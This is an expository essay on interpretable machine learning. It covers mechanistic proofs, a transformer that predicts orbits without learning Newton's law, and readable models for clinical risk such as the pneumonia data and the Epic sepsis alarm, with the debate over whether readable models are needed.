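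The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, which fall into three groups. The longest proof doesn't use the mechanism and runs the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every simplified version of an input in which only the largest number, the last number and one other number appear, it must be right on the input itself, so there are roughly 64³ cases to check instead of 64⁴. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the weights depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers. They group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

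| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder handling of variation between cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
| The same, with a crude error limit for one minor part | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each moving a score up or down by one point. If the effects are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total shift is usually around 10 points. But without a proof that they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for a shift of 100 points.

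Something similar happened with the transformers. The product of four matrices determines how the weights depend on the numbers, and it is very nearly one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. When they assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

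For a task this small, the long proof is clearly the best choice, since a modern graphics chip can do 140 trillion operations in seconds. But with ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs. Testing a random sample would still give a good estimate of average accuracy, but it could easily miss rare failures. A guarantee of average accuracy doesn't rule out such failures either, since even 99.92% accuracy on the four-number task leaves about 13,000 inputs wrong.

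The method may be more useful for grading explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it. Gross and colleagues found some support for this use, since among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. Yip and colleagues applied the method to their account of the neurons in modular addition and obtained a meaningful limit on the error without running the neurons on every pair of numbers.

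Extending the proofs to larger models has been difficult, partly because someone had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this and tries it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The researchers first train a second model, called a crosscoder, to describe the activity in all the language model's layers with one list of features, patterns of activity that ideally respond to something identifiable. They then build the proof from these features.

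This produced no useful guarantee for the whole language model, only for single layers of neurons. One reason is that errors grow from layer to layer. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by K and adds an error e of its own, then

new error ≤ K × old error + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the allowance after ten layers is already 10.23. The proof also treats each feature separately, while several features usually affect a neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature in an ordinary crosscoder accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalising overlap during training, which barely reduced how well the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity. That makes the approach more promising, but it is still far from a guarantee for even a small language model.

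### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This predicts where a planet will be but doesn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The same law explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

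The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planet stays put.

The researchers then tested what the transformer would do with a little information about a new task. They created 100 small sets of examples in which the answer depended in a simple way on a planet's true state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned, or briefly trained, a copy of the transformer on each set. If the transformer had organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It often made different predictions for them, and it sometimes made similar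 predictions for orbits in very different states.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force directly, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. They repeated this with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a short formula that matched the transformer's predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true states to a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

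The comparison favours the simple method, which was given the masses. The transformer had to predict forces that depend on a planet's mass, but it could not have learned that mass from the positions it saw, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path round a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, and by running a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal their masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. In the solar system test they also rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor.

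The five formulas are weaker evidence than the inaccurate force predictions they were fitted to. A formula search always returns a formula, so strange formulas may reflect only those inaccuracies rather than five laws of gravity inside the transformer.

A model can also fail the test despite having the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They showed each model an orbit and the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although models like these can easily state Newton's law.

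Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary, so at the start of training the transformer represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from its representation of the bins, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the transformer could hardly work out distances or forces.

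They therefore trained new transformers on simplified orbits with the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate when the transformers predicted many steps ahead. These transformers predicted orbits better than the ones that used bins. They then varied how many past positions the transformers received, and checked how well a weighted sum of the internal activity matched various physical quantities.

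| Past positions visible | Match with force (R²) | Match with the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The difference makes sense. For a short time step t, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

A network given only two positions must use the force to work out the acceleration, while one given 100 positions can predict the next by fitting an ellipse. The longer input also gave more accurate predictions, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. The network that learned Kepler's ellipses therefore did well at the task it was trained on, and nothing in that training favoured learning Newton's law of gravitation instead.

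Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the other details of the board.

Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data has a sun of the same strength, so the network learned nothing about how force depends on mass. Matching the network's activity to force shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues had tested for use by ablation. Restricting the network to two positions also supplies part of the physics, because Newton's mechanics is the reason two positions are enough. Someone who didn't already know the law might not think to impose that limit, or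 to look for force afterwards.

The two kinds of network would probably differ most if conditions changed. If a heavy star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would work better in unfamiliar cases.

### The cost of decoding a network

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort. Their network had 227,000 parameters, but most of them implement one repetitive method with five frequencies, and some far smaller networks have proved harder to understand. The analysis's success therefore may not mean that people could decode much larger networks with more staff.

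The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully understand a 10-parameter model that handles lists of two numbers, and more or less understand a 32-parameter model for lists of three. Despite substantial effort, they have not fully understood a 432-parameter model for lists of ten.

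The researchers hold that an explanation should let someone work out a network's accuracy from its parameters, without trying examples, at least as precisely as random testing would with the same amount of computing. For full understanding, they also count how many yes-or-no facts, or bits, someone has to check along the way. The 10-parameter network took about 40 bits, or four per parameter. But they checked each region of inputs in which the network follows a single linear formula. The number of such regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so the number of bits per parameter doesn't stay at four for deeper networks.

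In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers found a neuron that approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others that compute related quantities. Using the same idea, they built a larger network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. Eleven of the 16 neurons remained largely unexplained, and most of these have dense connections to the others. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still describes networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

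A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 230 million times the size of that network. Nobody could decode it by hand even if the effort per parameter stayed constant, and experience with the small networks suggests that this effort rises with complexity. Researchers who study large models have so far explained only parts of them. ARC is instead looking for algorithms that estimate a model's behaviour from its parameters. It concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this, since a computer could produce such an estimate without any person understanding the model.

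## Patient risk scores: readable models that match opaque ones

Nobody has to decode a neural network if a readable model predicts as well. Readable models often match networks on hospital records, and the best-known example predicts which pneumonia patients will die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict these deaths so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression.

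Their reason was that a third program, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive.

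Testing on held-back patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A model without the asthma rule would probably have scored slightly worse on them. The error would have appeared only after hospitals began to act on the predictions.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt treatment and so appear to be low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight in that model and change it to zero or a positive number.

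### Adding up curves

Logistic regression can't represent a risk that stays flat until the age of 50 and then climbs. A generalized additive model can, because it gives each input a curve instead of a single weight:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and b is a baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p, and g is ln(p / (1 − p)), the same transformation as in Google's flu equation. Each f is a curve that a person can plot and read. The pair terms, which a person can view as heat maps, cover effects that depend on two inputs at once. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

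An explainable boosting machine is Microsoft's version of this kind of model. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it builds the curves in rounds:

1. It starts by giving every patient the same risk, say 10%. The error is then 0.9 for each patient who died and −0.1 for each survivor.
2. It takes one input, such as age, and fits a very small decision tree to the errors. If the errors of patients over 70 are positive on average, the tree raises their scores.
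3. It adds a small part of this correction to the age curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input.
4. It goes through all the inputs many times, then looks for pairs of inputs that account for some of the remaining error.
5. It repeats the process on different samples of the patients and averages the curves.

Ordinary boosted trees, the usual opaque choice for this sort of data, also correct errors in rounds, but each tree can combine many inputs. Here each tree in the first stage uses only one input, so the thousands of trees for age add up to a single curve.

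Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 inputs and ten pair terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The table shows the risk calculation for an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, using the paper's rounded baseline and assuming that the patient's other terms cancel out.

| Term | Score | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
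| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

If this patient also had asthma and the asthma term subtracted half a point, the estimate would fall to 21%. A doctor who knew why asthmatics had survived could set the term to zero and restore the 30%. Even that may be too low. Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care, but the records contain too few untreated asthmatics to show how much higher.

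The curves also exposed problems that the 1990s project had missed, even though its researchers had readable models too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also received early care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no recorded values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero. Risk also jumps at age 67 and again at 86. These jumps remain unexplained, but they could reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance.

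This readability cost nothing in accuracy, as the AUCs show.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each AUC in that column has a standard error of about 0.01 and the exact ranking of the models is unreliable. The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s. According to the summary of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model was as accurate as the best of them.

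### A readable model with 4,456 terms

The second column of the table covers a much larger problem, predicting which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each, including test results, drugs and summaries of doctors' notes. The finished model has 4,456 terms.

Nobody could work through the whole model, so it fails the strictest of the three tests of readability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. It passes a looser one because each term has a plain meaning. Caruana and colleagues suggest reading the model one patient at a time, with the terms sorted by how much they add to that patient's risk. They say fewer than 100 terms often matter for any one person.

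For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, four of the top six terms count earlier hospital stays (40 in all, 19 of them in the last year), and the other two are doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. These terms give a doctor a good idea of the case, but they account for only 1.5 of the 4.8 points by which the patient's score exceeds the baseline. Many smaller terms supply the rest. The four counts also overlap, so how the model divides credit among them is partly arbitrary.

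Sorting the terms also doesn't guarantee that someone will find another dangerous pattern like the asthma rule, because one that affects a small group of patients could be far down the list. A doctor can check the curves for 56 terms in an afternoon, but with 4,456 terms a hospital would need a team or would have to leave most of them unchecked.

Other readable models of readmission have grown just as large. Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, trained one on about 1.2 million Medicare hospital stays. Its AUC of about 0.75 was competitive with those of boosted trees and a neural network, but it has 3,143 inputs, whose weights can differ among 32 groups of patients.

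### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, people should use a readable model from the start instead of building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards.

Part of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't, in practice, match the model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation instead. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't tell when. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model calculates them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race might reproduce the predictions quite well, although the model never uses race.

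Chang and colleagues knew exactly how their own model worked, so they could check whether an explanation of it was correct. They applied SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, and found that its explanations were inconsistent with the model's actual calculation.

This objection applies most strongly to explanations that only imitate a model's output. It applies less strongly to mechanistic accounts that researchers have tested by ablation, as Nanda and colleagues did, but no hospital could do that work for every model it buys.

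Rudin also points to practical costs. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It can involve more than 130 items of information, and typing errors in them have affected people's bail and parole. It also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge is supposed to weigh separately but may not know is missing. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

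- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- someone of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The comparison is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts, not a learning algorithm, designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if they were allowed to see it.

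Rudin's central claim is that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on fixed data. The team made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. A benchmark on fixed data would not measure this benefit. Rudin accepts that opaque models can be useful during a project, for example to find out what accuracy is possible.

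### Many models that fit equally well

One reason to expect a good readable model is that data rarely single out one best model. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f, and let L* be the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning*, list the study of these sets among ten major challenges for the field. If the set is large and varied, the argument goes, it probably includes a model that people can read.

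The argument is plausible for outcomes such as death or arrest, which depend on a great deal that isn't in the records. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can predict the difference from those records. Much of the extra detail in a complex model may therefore be noise.

A large set of models with nearly the same accuracy can still contain none that people can read. Engineers who train an image classifier from different random starting points get different networks that are about equally accurate, and nobody can read any of them. The argument is a reason to look for a readable model, but only the search can show whether one exists.

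It also limits what people can learn about the world from a readable model. If many models fit equally well, each model's curves are only one possible account of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their curves would change if they refitted the model with inputs added or removed.

### Accuracy on tables

The evidence for Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten kinds of model on a US health survey of 442,067 people. The models had to identify who had ever had a heart attack. Earlier work on such surveys had typically reported AUCs of about 0.89. But two of the usual inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often result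 from a heart attack, so they reveal the answer. The table shows four of the ten models with and without these two inputs.

| Model | With both | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (pretrained transformer) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two inputs lowered performance by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. With an ε of 0.005, all ten belong to the Rashomon set, including plain logistic regression. They don't all make the same predictions, though. The tree models' predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of explainable boosting, but the pretrained transformers' predictions correlated at only 0.83. Some of that difference may arise because the researchers weighted the rare heart-attack cases for every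 model except the transformers.

With a single screening cut-off, explainable boosting detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues adjusted each group's baseline and the terms involving sex, which cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0 but caused a few more false alarms. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and can also be done with an opaque model. The readable model had the advantage of showing where sex entered the calculation, including through pair terms with age, general health and smoking.

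The survey covers only people who survived a heart attack and reported it, so it can't show how well any of these models would predict future heart attacks.

In July 2026, Krishnamoorthy's *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* compared six methods on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, just above two kinds of boosted trees at 0.9174 and 0.9168. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial tests of how well the methods handle combinations of inputs. On the 24 real ones, the better of the two tree methods led by 0.9094 to 0.9080.

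Krishnamoorthy also counted the pieces someone would have to inspect to check each model in full. Explainable boosting had 3,273 on average, almost as many as one of the tree methods and nearly twice as many as the other, but its pieces are easier to read because they are neighbouring points on curves. Models with 120 to 131 pieces were less accurate, and on the real datasets the best of them trailed the best tree method by about 0.009. Models that were readable in the looser sense lost almost no accuracy. Rudin and colleagues themselves write that making a model very small almost always involves a trade-off.

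The choice of readable model matters too. In January 2026, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting ranked first and straight-line models were near the bottom. For choosing between two classes, explainable boosting had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't show whether readable ones match them. It does show that anyone who tries only a straight-line model may conclude too early that readable models are inadequate.

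Opaque models have also improved. Tabular foundation models are transformers trained in advance, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. They use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the rest, without further training. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public ranking of methods, ordinary neural networks and boosted trees held the top places. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 foundation models led both that ranking and a newer one with 142 datasets.

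These rankings use Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another but not by how much. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, perhaps by very little each time. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. If that holds generally, and explainable boosting only ties with boosted trees, then readable models now trail the best opaque ones on many tables. The gap was only 0.001 on the heart survey, but TabICL is one of the older foundation models, and *TabTune* suggests that foundation models may have a smaller advantage on large, well-labelled datasets like that one. A hospital would have to compare the models on its own records.

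### Images, text and long sequences

Rudin and colleagues contrast tables with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for each pixel, giving that pixel's contribution regardless of the others. Moving a cat a few centimetres to the left would change nearly every contribution. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would not help much, because even a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs, and recognising a cat takes far more than two pixels. Text and long sequences pose the same problem because the effect of a word or measurement depends on what came before it.

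Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that engineers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy. A network can, for example, compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples and display the matches. A person can then see which examples influenced the answer, but not how the network judged them similar. Rudin and colleagues call such models partially interpretable, and prefer fully readable ones where the data allow them.

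The pneumonia model itself depended on this kind of skill. Its inputs include whether the patient's chest X-ray showed fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, which someone had to record after looking at the X-ray. For the readmission models, people or programs had already turned doctors' notes and years of billing codes into columns of numbers. The readable models matched opaque ones only after this work, and a network that takes the X-ray itself as input is solving a different problem.

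### Whether people use readable models better

Rudin and colleagues claim that readable models let people decide whether to trust them, not that readability makes people trust them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though copying the predictions on ordinary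 apartments would have been more accurate than adjusting them.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

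Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the model more, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

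The participants were members of the public paid $2.50 or less for a short task, so doctors might behave differently with patients they know. But the results count against the assumption that showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. A simple warning about unusual cases helped more, and a hospital could add one to an opaque model too.

Visible weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail. The researchers in the 1990s caught the asthma rule in much the same way, by reading a model before any hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

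## The Epic sepsis alarm: deployment without inspection

Hospitals often use risk scores that their doctors have never been able to inspect. One of these scores triggers an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment helps, but doctors often can't tell early on whether a patient has sepsis.

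Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released its sepsis alarm in 2018. A program checks each patient's electronic record several times an hour and calculates a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alarm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as possibly the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

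### The test at Michigan

Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the alarm. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test, published in 2021, in which the university's researchers found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At the hospital's cut-off score of 6, the alarm missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The table scales the results to 1,000 stays.

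| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff therefore had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but about five of the 22 flagged patients with sepsis, so roughly one alert in 38 identified a patient whose treatment was late.

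At these rates, a ward that admits 25 patients a week would get four or five alerts a week, counting one per patient. About one alert every two weeks would be a real case, and the alarm would miss about one case a week. If staff rechecked patients every time the score passed the cut-off, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would check 109 patients for each case they found, according to Healthcare Innovation.

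The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common sepsis is:

share real = c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of patients who develop sepsis, c is the proportion of those cases that the alarm catches, and f is the proportion of other patients who set it off. At Michigan, c was 0.33, f was 0.17 and p was 0.066, which gives 12%. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same c and f give 4%, or one real case in 26 alerts. The AUC would be the same on both wards.

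Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, objecting among other things that Michigan had set the cut-off too low. But Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8. A higher one would have missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

### A simple formula that Epic kept private

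The version that Michigan tested was a penalised logistic regression, which is the readable kind of model that the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Doctors and outside researchers could not read the formula because Epic treated it as proprietary, not because it was too complex. The alarm resembles COMPAS in this respect, and the alarm's failure is not evidence about models that are too complex to read.

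A doctor who had seen the formula might have questioned the use of the patient's antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. The researchers took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood of very ill patients) as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The researchers then calculated the AUC using only the scores from before various points in the stay. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, age and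 past visits, but no doctors' orders.

| Scores counted | Epic's alarm | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before doctors showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Before doctors suspected sepsis, Epic's alarm was no better than guessing. Some of this drop in accuracy is expected, because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. The model without orders also became less accurate, but by less than Epic's alarm did.

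Epic's choice of what to predict made the problem worse. Its engineers identified past sepsis cases from billing codes and counted the illness as starting when a doctor intervened. They had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and the choice of definition helps to explain that range. Kamran and colleagues found the 0.47, and a study that used billing codes found the 0.83.

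### A more accurate version that is harder to read

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees. Hospitals fit it to their own past records before they switch it on. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, with the old version running unseen in the background. The new version had the higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare sites fairly, they set each cut-off so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

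| Health system | AUC | Cut-off needed | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version is unreliable in the first hour if the laboratory hasn't yet returned a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Michigan's alarm caught 60% of the remaining cases, or only about 42% of all cases.

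False alarms also remain a problem. If staff respond to every high score, they must handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

Epic's opaque model predicts better than the simple one it replaced. This doesn't show that hospitals need an opaque model, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and began fitting the model to each hospital. A fairer comparison would use the new definition to fit a logistic regression or an additive model to each hospital too.

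### When coding, treatment or patients change

An alarm's measured accuracy depends partly on how a hospital defines and records the illness. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. Under these definitions, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of the visits counted as sepsis, and the new version's AUCs were 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. A hospital can therefore make an alarm look better or worse by changing its definition of sepsis or its billing habits, even if the patients stay the same.

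Changes in care can affect a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital starts taking blood cultures from everyone who arrives with a fever. If a model has learned that a blood culture is a sign that a doctor is worried, it will give high scores to many patients whom nobody is worried about. The asthma finding in the pneumonia data had a similar cause, since that model had also learned the effects of doctors' decisions.

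An alarm can change treatment too. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and antibiotics, so if an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and the alarm as correct. Conversely, if early treatment prevents sepsis, the alarm will look false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version went live, which suggests that the first effect was small in their study.

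Patients also differ between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the alarm's original version at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 visits. The alarm did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had several illnesses, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Similarly, the second version was least accurate at Michigan and Oregon, whose large referral hospitals treat more complicated cases, and most accurate where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

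### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should demand careful evidence that a system is accurate at its particular task, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Medicine also has a long history of plausible explanations that led to useless or harmful treatments.

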